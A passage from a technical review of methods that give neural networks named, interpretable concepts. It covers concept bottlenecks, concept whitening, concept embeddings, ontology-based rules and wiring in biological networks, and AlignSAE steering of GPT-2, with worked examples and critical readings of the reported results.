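On average, the model's answer with concepts helped people little more than the answer alone, and the differences between the three kinds of help were not statistically significant. The sparrow study gives some evidence that corrections helped. People changed 33% of the wrong concepts and only 5% of the right ones, and they classified 88% of birds correctly when they changed a concept, compared with 79% when they didn't. The email study found no such benefit, perhaps because concepts such as "time pressure" are a matter of judgement.

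However, the participants chose when to change concepts, so the 88% may partly reflect motivated people or easier photographs. About a third of those who could change concepts never did. The large gains in Koh and colleagues' simulations therefore may not carry over to real use.

Long lists of concepts make corrections even slower. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) ranks the concepts so that a person can check the most useful ones first. Each new concept should reveal a lot about the answer and overlap little with those already chosen, so after "red breast", "beak shape" would be chosen before "red chest". The model learns to predict from the first 8 concepts, the first 16, and so on, and the person stops checking once the answer is right.

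They prove that the expected number of checks can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the list's length. If each level doubles the number of concepts, this requires the probability of having to stop at a given level to halve from one level to the next. On the birds, they estimated that it falls by less than 4% per level. At that rate, with doubling levels, their theorem implies that the expected number of checks grows almost in proportion to the length of the list.

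### Concept whitening

A bottleneck forces every prediction through the list. Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, instead line up some of a layer's axes with named concepts and leave the other axes for whatever else the network needs. Their method transforms a representation z in two steps:

z′ = QᵀW(z − μ)

The first step, whitening, subtracts the average μ and applies a matrix W, so that every axis has a variance of 1 and no two axes are correlated. Whitened data stays whitened under any rotation, so the second step can use the rotation Q that gives each concept's examples the highest average value on the axis assigned to that concept.

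Suppose that after whitening, pictures of aeroplanes average (0.6, 0.8) and pictures of beds average (−0.8, 0.6). Taking these two directions as the new axes turns the averages into (1, 0) and (0, 1). Saxe et al. and Locatello et al. showed that data alone can leave the rotation of a hidden layer undetermined. Concept whitening uses labelled examples to choose the rotation.

The examples of a concept can come from a different dataset than the one used for the main task. Chen and colleagues trained networks to recognise scenes and took their concept examples from cropped pictures in MS COCO, which labels 80 kinds of object. They replaced a normalisation layer in a trained network with their own and trained for one more pass through the data, updating the rotation after every 20 batches. With three concepts at a time, accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the original. For ResNet-50,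 it rose from 54.7% to 54.9%.

Whitening also made the concepts easier to tell apart. Chen and colleagues divided the similarity between pictures of different concepts by the similarity between pictures of the same concept. The ratio was 0.94 in an ordinary network and 0.35 with whitening. Without whitening, but with a cross-entropy penalty that tied units in the layer to concepts, it was 0.85. So labels can make a unit accurate without separating its concept from the others in the rest of the layer.

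An axis can only represent what its layer can detect. The "airplane" axis responded to white or grey objects on a blue background in an early layer, but to aeroplanes in a late one. Chen and colleagues tested whether the network used an axis by shuffling that axis's values between pictures. Shuffling "airplane" made the network much worse at recognising airfields but hardly affected how well it recognised bedrooms.

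Whitening has a serious drawback for an ontology, because related concepts are correlated. If half of all pictures show an animal and a tenth show a dog, the correlation between "animal" and "dog" is

(0.1 − 0.5 × 0.1) / √(0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 0.33

When two concepts are correlated, their axes cannot both follow them exactly, because whitening forces the correlation between the axes to 0. Chen and colleagues recognise this problem for pairs such as "airplane" and "sky", and suggest giving each general topic its own group of axes and allowing correlations within a group.

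### Concept embedding models

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, keep the bottleneck but give each concept a vector, or list of numbers, instead of a single number. For each input, the network computes one vector for the concept being present, c⁺, and another for it being absent, c⁻. It also estimates the probability p that the concept is present, and passes on the mixture

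pc⁺ + (1 − p)c⁻

If c⁺ is (1, 0), c⁻ is (0, 1) and p is 0.1, the mixture is (0.1, 0.9). If a person sees that the concept is present and sets p to 1, the later layers receive (1, 0) instead. To prepare the model for such corrections, training randomly replaces p with the true label a quarter of the time.

The vectors can recover accuracy that single numbers lose. On an artificial task whose concepts left out much of the necessary information, concept embedding models beat ordinary bottlenecks by up to 45 percentage points. On photographs of celebrities, with only six concepts for 256 classes, they beat a network trained without concepts by 5 points. On the birds, *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (2026) reports 81.8% for a concept embedding model and 81.7% for an ordinary network. Saralajew and colleagues report 76.9% for a concept embedding model and 72.6% for a joint bottleneck.

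A simpler way to recover accuracy is to add unlabelled units to the bottleneck. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that correcting the concepts then had little effect, probably because the extra units already encoded the answer. Concept embedding models responded much better to corrections. They also lost little accuracy after a few wrong corrections, but this may be because even the wrong vector contains information about the answer.

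This extra information makes the vectors harder to interpret than single numbers. Both c⁺ and c⁻ depend on the whole input, so two birds with white wings can have different vectors for "white wings". Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that birds of the same species had similar vectors for this concept. They describe this as a useful hierarchy, but it also means that the vector contains information about species that the name "white wings" doesn't indicate.

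The extra information isn't always usable either. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) tested models on pictures of artificial robots, with one relevant concept missing from the list. A concept embedding model's vectors contained the missing information about robots with unfamiliar feet, since a classifier trained on those robots' vectors predicted their foot shape with 99% accuracy. But a classifier trained on robots with familiar feet was only 30% to 90% accurate on the unfamiliar ones, and the model itself made little use of the information.

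### Sparse concept anchoring

Sparse concept anchoring fixes the places of a few concepts and lets the rest of the representation form freely. Fraser and Wielopolski tested it on an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input and then reconstructs it. The inputs were colours, and the compressed representation had four or five dimensions. They scaled each representation z to a length of 1 and chose the first axis, v, as the direction for red. For examples labelled "red", they added the penalty

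1 − z · v

which is 0 when z points exactly along the axis, 1 at a right angle and 2 in the opposite direction. Another penalty pushed apart any representations that were almost identical, to stop all the colours from crowding together. An average of 83 labels among 96,064 examples was enough to put red in the right place in all 60 training runs, although some of the labels were noisy.

Removing the part of each representation that pointed towards red suppressed that colour at run time. Red came out as dark grey, with a squared error of 0.28, while lime, purple, cyan, black, grey and white were unaffected. Permanently deleting the first dimension was less precise, raising the error by 0.33 for red and by 0.34 for cyan, red's opposite, because that dimension also encoded cyan.

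In a second version, a further penalty pushed all colours away from the red axis, and only the labelled examples were pulled back to it. Deleting the dimension then removed red and left cyan intact. Assigning a concept to a known dimension therefore does not keep other concepts out of that dimension. The results come from the most selective of the good runs in each experiment, and permanent deletion varied more between runs than suppression did.

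Colours are an easy test because their similarities are exact and a few dimensions describe them completely. Fraser and Wielopolski have not shown that the method works for language, where labels are less clear and a network might represent the concept through another path. They also expect that the penalties could start to conflict with each other as the number of anchored concepts grows.

### How the methods compare

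| Method | Labels | Accuracy cost | What it leaves unconstrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck | Every concept for every training example, or scores from another model | None on the knees; from under 1 to about 12 percentage points in recent tests | Whatever else the concept values encode |
| Concept whitening | Example pictures of each concept, possibly from another collection | Within 1 point with three concepts | The unnamed axes, which the prediction can also use |
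| Concept embedding | The same as a bottleneck, but it copes better with a short list | Little or none on birds and faces | The contents of each concept's vectors |
| Sparse anchoring | A few dozen examples per concept in the colour test | Almost none for colours; unknown for larger networks | Every concept without an anchor |

The need for labels is the main obstacle to using these methods with a large ontology. Labelling the bird photographs one by one for 112 concepts takes about 1.3 million judgements, and WordNet has roughly a thousand times as many concepts. Whitening and anchoring need far fewer labels per concept, but they have been tested on at most a handful of concepts at once. Concept bottlenecks and concept embedding models have handled over a hundred, and only these two force every prediction to go through the named concepts.

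## Building an ontology's relations into a network

An ontology's relations can supply some of the labels that named units need. In the small ontology of organisms, animals, plants, dogs and oaks, labelling a photograph "dog" provides targets for all five units. Some researchers turn the relations into rules that a network's outputs should satisfy during training. This makes the outputs more consistent, but they can satisfy the rules even when the units have the wrong meanings. Other researchers use the relations to decide which units connect. This can help when training data is scarce, but in most controlled comparisons scrambled connections work just as well.

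### Excluding impossible combinations

In 2014, Jia Deng and colleagues introduced label-relation graphs for classifying images. The graph has one kind of link for is-a relations and another for labels that exclude each other. The classifier assigns zero probability to any combination of labels that breaks a relation, and rescales the other probabilities to add up to 1.

Suppose that a network gives a photograph a probability of 0.9 for "dog" and 0.3 for "animal". Treating the two as independent, the rule "dogs are animals" changes the probabilities as follows:

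| Combination | Before | Allowed | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog and animal | 0.27 | Yes | 0.73 |
| Dog but not animal | 0.63 | No | 0 |
| Animal but not dog | 0.03 | Yes | 0.08 |
| Neither | 0.07 | Yes | 0.19 |

The probability of "dog" is now 0.73 and that of "animal" is 0.73 + 0.08 = 0.81, so the more general concept is more probable. The method can also learn from labels at different levels. If someone labels a photograph "animal", training raises the combined probability of the two rows that include "animal", without treating the photograph as an example of "not a dog".

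Relations can exclude most combinations of concepts. Five yes-or-no concepts have 32 combinations, but the ontology of organisms allows only six: none of the concepts, "organism" alone, "organism" with "animal" or "plant", and the full chains down to "dog" and "oak". In any tree where neighbouring branches exclude each other, n concepts have n + 1 allowed combinations.

### Turning a rule into a penalty

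*A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (2017) leaves the outputs as they are and adds a penalty for breaking the rules. The penalty, called the semantic loss, is

−ln P(the rule holds)

where P comes from treating the outputs as independent probabilities. In the dog example, the rule fails only for "dog but not animal", so it holds with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.37. The loss is −ln 0.37 ≈ 0.99.

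Raising "animal" to 0.8 would reduce the loss to 0.20, and lowering "dog" to 0.2 would reduce it to 0.15. The rule does not determine which change is right. If d is the probability of "dog" and a that of "animal", and each is computed from a raw score with the usual S-shaped function, training pushes the "animal" score a/(1 − d) times as strongly as the "dog" score. Here the ratio is 0.3/0.1 = 3, so training mainly raises "animal". If the probabilities were 0.7 for "dog" and 0.1 for "animal", the ratio would be 1/3 and training would mainly lower "dog". In both cases, the output with the probability closer to 0.5 changes more, whether or not it is the wrong one.

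A network could also avoid the penalty by never detecting a dog, so the semantic loss has to accompany an ordinary loss based on labels.

Treating the outputs as independent causes a further problem, because "dog" and "animal" are related. Suppose a blurred photograph shows either a dog or a rock, and the network gives both "dog" and "animal" a probability of 0.9. These values are reasonable, but the formula gives a 9% chance that the photograph shows a dog that is not an animal. The resulting loss of 0.09 pushes the network to be more certain than the photograph justifies.

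For some rules, this pressure towards certainty is useful. If a picture belongs to exactly one of three classes, outputs of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 satisfy the rule with probability 3 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.375, whereas 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 satisfy it with probability of about 0.75. The network can therefore learn from unlabelled pictures by raising its output for one class and lowering the others. *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* used this rule on three standard image collections in which only some pictures had labels, and reports results at or near the state of the art at the time. This shows that a rule can make up for missing labels, but "exactly one class" is much simpler than most relations in an ontology.

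### Logic Tensor Networks

Many facts in an ontology apply to all things of a kind, such as "every dog is an animal", or assert that something exists, such as "every dog has a head". In *Logic Tensor Networks*, Serafini and d'Avila Garcez (2016) proposed a way to train on such facts, written as logical formulas. Each object is a list of numbers, each concept is a function that gives a truth value between 0 and 1, and arithmetic replaces the logical connectives. Training adjusts the functions to make the whole set of formulas as true as possible. A 2020 paper, also titled *Logic Tensor Networks*, expresses classification, regression, clustering and the prediction of missing links in this form.

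For "if dog, then animal", a common fuzzy formula is 1 − d + da. The values above give 1 − 0.9 + 0.27 = 0.37, the same as the probability in the semantic loss. But the two methods can give different results. "If dog, then dog" is true whatever the photograph shows, so its semantic loss is 0. The fuzzy formula gives 1 − 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 when d is 0.5, so training would penalize the network even though the statement cannot be false. Other versions of fuzzy logic avoid this problem but have different ones.

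To judge "every dog is an animal", the method has to combine the truth values u₁, …, uₙ for n photographs. *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks* (2026) gives the usual formulas for "for all" and "there exists":

for all: 1 − ((1/n) Σ (1 − uᵢ)ᵖ)^(1/p)

there exists: ((1/n) Σ uᵢᵖ)^(1/p)

The number p sets how strict "for all" is. If a rule has truth values of 1, 1 and 0.37 for three photographs, "for all" gives 0.79 when p is 1 (the plain average), 0.64 when p is 2 and 0.44 when p is 10. A large p makes training concentrate on the worst violation. This suits definitions, but it could do harm if the photograph is mislabelled or the rule has exceptions, as most of the assertions in Cyc do.

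*sLTN* (2026) adapts the method to structured data and lists versions for events over time, image transformers, and training on data that must stay private.

### Reasoning shortcuts

A rule constrains how concepts relate, but not what each one means. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, studied networks that detect concepts and then reason with them using fixed rules. Such a network can give accurate answers even when its concepts don't mean what their names suggest, which they call a reasoning shortcut.

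Suppose that each picture shows two lamps, and that the network has to determine whether exactly one of them is on. It has two named units, "left lamp on" and "right lamp on", and a fixed rule, a XOR b, which is true when exactly one of a and b is true. The training labels give only the final answer. If both units learn to detect lamps that are off, every answer is still right:

| Left lamp | Right lamp | Units if inverted | Answer |
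|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 1, 1 | No |
| Off | On | 1, 0 | Yes |
| On | Off | 0, 1 | Yes |
| On | On | 0, 0 | No |

The fault appears when someone uses the units for something else. With inverted units, the rule "both lamps are on" gives the wrong answer when both lamps are on or both are off. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato and Teso, 2023) likewise warns that shortcuts lead to poor performance on data unlike the training data.

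*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) treats shortcuts as unintended ways of remapping the concepts that are nevertheless optimal for training. In the lamp example, one can count them. If both units see the whole picture, each picture where the answer is "no" could produce either 0, 0 or 1, 1, and each picture where it is "yes" could produce either 0, 1 or 1, 0. That makes 2⁴ = 16 possible mappings, only one of which is correct. The table shows how many remain after each of several remedies, including the correct one:

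| Remedy | Both units see both lamps | Each unit sees only its own lamp |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 2 |
| The units must allow the picture to be rebuilt | 4 | 2 |
| The network must also learn whether both lamps are on | 4 | 1 |
| Concept labels for pictures with both lamps on | 8 | 1 |
| Concept labels for all four kinds of picture | 1 | 1 |

Rebuilding the picture does not rule out inverted units, because an inverted unit carries as much information as a correct one. Labels work well if each unit receives only its own lamp as input, since one labelled case then fixes what every unit means. If the units receive the whole picture, labels fix their meaning only in the cases covered. Marconato and Teso discuss limitations of both remedies. Marconato and colleagues analysed several remedies in theory and in experiments, and concluded that shortcuts are hard to deal with and that they cast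 doubt on how interpretable existing systems are.

A shortcut that can't be ruled out may still be detectable. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* lists awareness of shortcuts as one thing that helps. For example, a builder could train several networks from different random seeds. If half of them learned inverted lamps, all the networks would give the same answers, but their average value for each lamp would be about 0.5, which would warn the builder of a shortcut.

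The ontology of organisms has the same weakness, because swapping its animal and plant branches leaves every relation true. A few labelled photographs of dogs would rule out the swap. Relations can therefore spread the information in labels to other concepts, but they can't replace labels altogether.

### Rules as connections

Relations can also determine the connections between units. Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik developed an early method of this kind, KBANN (knowledge-based artificial neural networks), and described it in full in 1994. It translates a set of rules into a network that follows them before training.

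For example, an "animal" unit could receive input from a "dog" unit and a "cat" unit, each with a weight of 4, and subtract 2. If one input is 1 and the other is 0, the total is 2, which the S-shaped function turns into 0.88. If both are 0, the total is −2, which becomes 0.12, so the unit computes "dog or cat". Subtracting 6 instead would make it compute "and", since it would need both inputs. KBANN next adds weak connections that aren't in the rules and trains the whole network on examples, which can correct mistakes in the rules.

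In an early test of KBANN, Towell, Shavlik and Michiel Noordewier used 106 DNA sequences, half of which were promoters, the places where a cell starts to read a gene. KBANN misclassified 4 sequences and an ordinary network 8. A difference of four sequences is weak evidence that rules can help when examples are scarce.

Biologists later revived the approach on a much larger scale, because their ontologies contain thousands of relations and their datasets often have far more measurements than patients. These networks usually take only the connections from the ontology. The weights start at random, so the connections determine which genes can influence a unit but not how they influence it.

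The best-known example is DCell, which Ma, Yu and colleagues described in *Using deep learning to model the hierarchical structure and function of a cell* (2018). It predicts how well yeast grows after losing one or two genes. Each term in the Gene Ontology, such as DNA repair, has its own group of units, which receives input only from the genes assigned to that term and from the more specific terms below it. The effect of deleting a gene therefore passes up through the hierarchy to a final unit that predicts growth. *Biology‐informed neural networks learn nonlinear representations from omics data* notes that Lin and colleagues had already used biological wiring to simplify measurements from single cells, and found that networks wired this way outperformed fully connected ones.

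Ma and colleagues found that DCell simulated growth nearly as accurately as laboratory observations. The Ideker Lab, which built it, reports significant gains in accuracy over earlier approaches. To find which parts of the cell matter for a prediction, the researchers measured how much better a group of units predicted growth than the groups below it. About 21% of the subsystems accounted for 80% of the importance. The researchers also used CliXO, a hierarchy that a program inferred from gene data, so this kind of wiring does not require a hand-written ontology.

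A unit's name is weaker evidence of what the unit represents in DCell than in a concept bottleneck. A bottleneck's "red wings" unit is trained to match labels, but DCell has no labels for the state of DNA repair in each yeast strain. A DCell unit's name shows only which genes it can receive information from. The direction of a unit's scale is also arbitrary in networks that use tanh, because tanh(−x) = −tanh(x). Flipping the sign of the unit's offset and of every weight into and out of it flips the sign of its values and leaves all predictions unchanged. A high value could therefore mean that a process is working or that it is broken.

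### P-NET

In *Biologically informed deep neural network for prostate cancer discovery*, Elmarakeby, Hwang and colleagues (2021) applied similar wiring to patient data. Their network, P-NET, uses mutations and changes in the number of gene copies to tell primary prostate tumours from metastatic ones that resist hormone treatment. Genes feed into specific pathways (sets of molecules that work together on some process), which feed into broader ones. P-NET has 3,007 pathways in total.

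The data came from 1,013 tumours, of which 333 were resistant. P-NET reached an AUC of 0.93. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen resistant tumour a higher score than a randomly chosen primary one, so guessing gives 0.5. P-NET also correctly classified 73% of primary tumours and 80% of metastatic tumours from two other studies.

P-NET also did better than dense networks, in which every unit in a layer connects to every unit in the next. A dense network with as many units and layers had 14 million parameters and was less accurate. Elmarakeby and colleagues trained a smaller dense network with the same number of parameters as P-NET. P-NET had a higher average AUC for every amount of training data, but the difference was statistically significant only with up to 500 tumours. This fits the idea that prior knowledge helps most when data is scarce, but it doesn't show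 that the biological knowledge is responsible, because P-NET is also sparse (most possible connections are missing), and sparsity alone can prevent a network from learning noise.

### Scrambling the biology

To separate the two explanations, researchers can compare the network with one whose wiring is equally sparse but biologically meaningless. Suppose genes A, B and C belong to one pathway and D, E and F to another. A scrambled version might connect A, D and F to the first pathway unit and B, C and E to the second. The number of connections stays the same, but the units no longer correspond to real pathways.

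In *Visible neural networks for multi-omics integration*, Selby, Jakhmola and colleagues (2025) reviewed 86 papers on neural networks wired according to biological knowledge and found that the field lacks standard benchmarks, software tools and terminology.

Verplaetse, Passemiers and colleagues (*Large sample size and nonlinear sparse models outline epistatic effects*, 2023) ran the scrambled comparison on genetic data from 3,318 people with inflammatory bowel disease and 480 people without it. Their networks summarised each of 23,177 genes as one number. In the biological version, each gene connected to one of its pathways in the KEGG database.

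| Connections between genes and pathway units | AUC | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No pathway units | 0.753 | 24,379 |
| Every gene to every unit | 0.743 | 6,515,063 |
| Each gene to one of its KEGG pathways | 0.758 | 25,503 |
| Each gene to one random unit | 0.759 | 25,503 |

Sparse wiring did better than dense wiring, but biological wiring did no better than random wiring. Verplaetse and colleagues also tried two methods that learn the connections from the data. Both did worse, and the researchers suspect that choosing the connections gave the network another way to fit noise. Random wiring also has a practical advantage, because any number of versions can be generated. Averaging the predictions of 100 randomly wired networks raised the AUC to 0.774.

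This is not a strong test of the ontology. Two thirds of the genes had no known KEGG pathway, and the researchers attached them all to one dummy unit, so most of the gene connections carried no pathway information. The network without pathway units was also nearly as accurate as the one with KEGG pathways, which left little room for correct wiring to help. But including every known gene-pathway link, instead of one per gene, did not help either (AUC 0.756).

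In the broadest comparison, *Sparsity is All You Need*, Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues (2025) took 15 published models, including P-NET, and replaced the biological links in each with random ones, keeping the same sparsity. The models' tasks included classifying cancers and predicting survival and drug responses. The researchers ran each version 20 times on different splits of the data.

Of the 15 models, three did significantly better with scrambled pathways than with real ones, and the other 12 showed no significant difference. A single lucky scramble probably doesn't explain this, because the researchers generated 30 scrambles for each of five models and got similar results. They also removed the most predictive inputs, in case these were hiding a benefit of the real pathways, and still found no significant difference.

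Finding no significant difference doesn't prove that real and scrambled pathways are equally good, since 20 runs could miss a small advantage. Still, none of the models showed a benefit from real pathways, which is striking because several were published partly because of their biological wiring.

Caranzano and colleagues also tested whether biological pathways are at least a reliable guide to the right number of connections. In five models, they removed between 60% and 99% of the connections at random. Two of the models were significantly more accurate at the best of these levels than at the pathways' level. The best level was chosen using the test data, which favours it somewhat, but their advice to tune the sparsity seems sound.

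They suggest several reasons why the pathways failed. Databases omit many genes, including some that matter for the disease, and describe pathways as fixed, although real ones change with the state of the cell. The units may also each represent several unrelated things at once despite the wiring, which would be another case of superposition.

### Where correct wiring helped

Real biological links sometimes improve accuracy. *Graph Structured Neural Networks for Perturbation Biology* describes a network whose connections follow known interactions between molecules. The network performed 24% better on average with the true interactions than with scrambled ones (95% confidence interval 11% to 40%), and scrambling made it worse in all three experiments. Even the scrambled version outperformed several other kinds of network, so part of the benefit came from the design. Scrambling left the list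 of molecules unchanged, so the 24% measures only the value of the links. Knowing which molecules to include might add to the benefit.

The result may differ because the network had to predict how cells respond to interventions, and the links describe how an effect spreads from one molecule to the next. Knowing which genes belong to a pathway gives much less information about this. But this can't be the whole explanation, because some of the models that Caranzano and colleagues tested also used interactions and gained nothing from them. Across the three studies, correct wiring improved accuracy in one of 17 models.

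A recent clinical classifier provides some further support for ontologies. Szwed, Bazan and colleagues, in *Utilizing Concept Ontologies for Designing Neural Network-Based Classifiers*, introduced CANON, a network that groups a patient's measurements according to a hierarchy of medical concepts. They tested it on two sets of patients:

| | Vasculitis | Narrowed heart arteries |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 848 | 200 |
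| Measurements per patient | 142 | 593 |
| CANON's AUC | 0.943 | 0.948 |

CANON had the highest average AUC on both. It was significantly better than all four methods in the statistical tests that don't use decision trees. Against methods that combine many decision trees, it was significantly better in only one of four comparisons, with random forests on the heart patients. The ontology therefore helped make a neural network competitive with standard tools, but not clearly better.

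Szwed and colleagues also removed parts of CANON to see what each contributed. Organising the measurements into concepts measurably improved results for the heart patients, who had the most measurements and were the harder group. A mechanism that combines information in a set direction did not improve accuracy, and the researchers kept it only to make the network easier to interpret. If the first result comes from a comparison with a network that has no groups, grouping alone could explain the improvement. A comparison with a network that has random groups of the same sizes would test whether the medical meaning of the concepts matters.

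### Whether the explanations survive

Builders might accept ontology-based wiring that doesn't improve accuracy if it makes the network easier to understand. In P-NET, an encouraging example, Elmarakeby and colleagues scored each unit's importance with DeepLIFT, which traces a prediction back through the network. The highest-scoring genes included several known to drive prostate cancer and a less expected one, MDM4. When the researchers disabled MDM4 in prostate cancer cells, the cells multiplied more slowly.

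But identifying important genes may not require an ontology. Caranzano and colleagues compared the importance of genes and other inputs in real and scrambled versions of four models. In one model, 21 of the top 100 inputs had known links to tumours when the pathways were real, and 20 did when they were scrambled. In another, genes associated with Alzheimer's disease had significantly higher importance in both versions. In the other two, the rankings from the real and scrambled versions agreed only partly, with correlations of 0.40 and 0.56.

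These tests concern the inputs, which have the same names however the network is wired. They do not test explanations that mention pathways, which are the main thing the ontology adds. In a scrambled network, the unit called "DNA repair" could get a high score, but the explanation would be false because the unit would receive information from unrelated genes. Correct wiring avoids that error, although the score may still be unreliable.

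Esser-Skala and Fortelny (2023), in *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*, retrained P-NET 50 times, changing only the random starting weights. The networks were about equally accurate, but many importance scores changed. In two of the layers, the unit that ranked first in the published network usually ranked second in the others. In DTox, another biologically wired model, the correlation between the scores from two training runs ranged from −0.98 to 0.98, so two runs could produce nearly opposite rankings.

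The wiring itself also affects the scores. Esser-Skala and Fortelny gave P-NET artificial data in which every input predicted the answer perfectly, so no gene or pathway should have scored higher than any other, but some units consistently did. In a second test, they shuffled the patients' diagnoses, which left nothing real to learn. The network's predictions on new patients were no better than chance, but its importance scores were similar in size to those from the real data and had a correlation of 0.48 with them. Units that could receive information from many others tended to score highly in both cases.

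To correct for this, the researchers subtracted each unit's scores with shuffled diagnoses from its scores with the real ones. AR, the gene for the male hormone receptor, still scored well above the background, as did MDM4. TP53, a well-known cancer gene, fell below the background. Its high original score therefore mostly reflected its position in the network, though the gene may still be relevant to the disease.

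Esser-Skala and Fortelny then trained P-NET separately on four kinds of cancer. The original importance scores were suspiciously similar across cancers, with correlations between 0.55 and 0.83. After the correction, the correlations ranged from −0.02 to 0.47, which they take as a sign that the corrected scores are more specific to each cancer. That is plausible, but subtracting one set of noisy scores from another would also lower the correlations.

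## Adding named features to a trained language model

Pretraining a large language model is expensive, so several research groups have added named features to already trained models. They freeze most or all of the model's weights and train a small extra part. For simple facts in a small model, researchers can use the named features to identify a concept and change the output in the expected way. But they train the extra part to represent those concepts, so its success does not show that the model had them as separate units before they added it.

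In 2022, Mert Yuksekgonul, Maggie Wang and James Zou proposed post-hoc concept bottleneck models, which add a layer of named concepts to a trained network instead of building a new network around one. This is harder with a language model, because a short list of concepts can't carry all the information the model needs to write text. One solution is to put the named features alongside thousands of unnamed ones. Another is to pass everything through the named concepts and retrain the later layers to work with only that information.

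### How AlignSAE works

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) took the first approach in *AlignSAE*. They attached a sparse autoencoder to one layer of a frozen model and divided the autoencoder's features into two groups. Each concept in the ontology gets one feature, called a slot, and another 10,000 or 100,000 features are not assigned to any concept.

Training has two stages. The SAE first learns to reconstruct the layer's activations without labels, for 100 passes through the data. The labels come in during a second stage of 500 passes, which minimises

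L = L_rec + 0.001 L_sparse + L_bind + 0.01 L_decor + 0.5 L_answer

| Term | What it penalises | What it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction and sparsity (L_rec, L_sparse) | Errors in the rebuilt activations, and activity in the free features | Losing information the model needs, or using too many features at once |
| Binding (L_bind) | A low share of slot activity for the right concept | Concepts ending up in the wrong slot or spread over several |
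| Decorrelation (L_decor) | Slots and free features that rise and fall together | A second copy of the concept among the free features |
| Answer prediction (L_answer) | Errors in predicting the answer's first token from the right slot | Slots that identify the concept but carry nothing useful for the answer |

The binding term converts the slots' values into shares that add up to 1, using the softmax function. Suppose that a question asks where someone was born, and that the slots for "birth city", "employer" and "major" have values of 3, 1 and 0. The share for "birth city" is

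e³ / (e³ + e¹ + e⁰) ≈ 0.84

and the loss is −ln 0.84 ≈ 0.17. Adding 2 to all three values would leave the loss unchanged, so this term makes the right slot the strongest without requiring the others to be silent.

The slots also compete, because their shares add up to at most 1. This is a problem for an is-a hierarchy. A text about a dog should activate both "dog" and "animal", but their shares cannot both be close to 1. The version Yang and colleagues tested therefore suits a flat list of concepts of which exactly one applies. They leave hierarchical ontologies to future work.

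The decorrelation term could also leave a copy of the concept largely unpenalized if the copy is spread thinly over many features. The term sums squared covariances, so a covariance of 0.1 with one free feature adds 0.01 to the penalty, whereas a covariance of 0.001 with each of 100 features adds only 0.0001 in total.

The answer term may even encourage leakage. It trains a small network to predict the answer's first token from a single number, the value of the right slot. The value can help only if it varies with the answer, perhaps 3.1 for Boston and 3.4 for Chicago. The "birth city" slot would then encode which city it is, although its name indicates only what the question is about.

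The unlabelled first stage seems worth keeping. Without it, a measure of redundancy among the free features rose from 4.76 to 157.80. Yang and colleagues also warn that training with all the terms from the start can make the binding unstable.

### Questions about invented people

The main experiment used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and 1,000 invented people. Each person had a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city. Yang and colleagues trained GPT-2 on biographies of these people and questions about them, then froze it. The frozen model was therefore already specialized in the six relations that the slots would represent.

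The SAE learned from two phrasings of each question, such as "Where did Alice go to college?", and the researchers held back two others, such as "What is Alice's alma mater?". They trained a separate SAE for each of GPT-2's 12 layers, numbered from 0. The middle layers gave the best results:

| | Layer 0 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Right slot strongest, test questions | 23.8% | 100% |
| Right slot strongest, unseen phrasings | 16.5% | 91.2% |
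| Successful swaps | 4% | 85% |
| Reconstruction error | 0.0000653 | 0.0742 |

With six slots, guessing would be right 16.7% of the time, so the slots at layer 0 were useless for unseen phrasings.

Each slot's value is a weighted sum of layer 6's activations, with negative results set to zero. The high binding scores at that layer therefore show only that a simple linear classifier can tell which of six relations a question is about, and the wording of these questions almost states the relation. Yang and colleagues also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write freer paraphrases, such as a request for "the calendar date that marks Todd Raul Hanson's arrival". GPT-2 often couldn't answer these, so the main results leave them out.

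### Swapping one concept for another

The swaps are stronger evidence, because they test whether a slot can change what the model does. The researchers ask about one relation, add the direction v_j of another relation's slot to the activations h, and let the model continue from

h′ = h + αv_j

where α is the strength. A swap succeeds only if the model gives the correct value of the new relation for that person. When asked for Grace Wendy Rivera's work city with the "university" direction added, GPT-2 answered "Florida International University", which is where she studied.

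At a given strength, the added vector is the same for every person, so it can't contain the name of the university. The model must be retrieving the name from what it learned about Rivera. The direction apparently makes the model retrieve a particular kind of fact, as a slot named after a relation should.

How often a swap succeeds depends on its strength. At layer 6, 54% of swaps succeeded at a strength of 1, 85% at 2 and 23% at 10. Many failed swaps still produced the right kind of answer. At a strength of 10, a swap from "university" to "major" produced "Geography", which is a major, but the person had studied physical therapy. Among failed swaps, the share with the right kind of answer rose from 74.7% at strength 2 to 83.0% at strength 10, and Yang and colleagues suggest that stronger interventions set the kind of answer more reliably. But across all swaps, including successful ones,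 that share fell from about 96% to 87%.

The abstract and appendix both report a higher success rate of 94.8%, but neither specifies the layer or strength used. This rate doesn't match the sweep at layer 6, and the best result under the appendix's definition of the measure is 85%. The lower figure is safer to use.

Reconstruction error was about 1,100 times higher at layer 6 than at layer 0. Yang and colleagues see this as a tradeoff for clear slots. The comparison may exaggerate the tradeoff, since GPT-2's activations tend to be larger in later layers and larger activations produce larger errors. Adding a direction to the original activations, as in the formula above, also avoids the reconstruction error. The appendix describes a second way to swap, in which the researchers turn off the old slot, turn on the new one and give the model the SAE's reconstructed activations, which include the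 reconstruction error.

The evidence about side effects is weak. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the fluency of GPT-2's free writing at 2.0 out of 5 without intervention and 2.1 with one. By then GPT-2 could write little except biographies, and the rating without intervention came from only five texts, so the test could easily have missed some damage.

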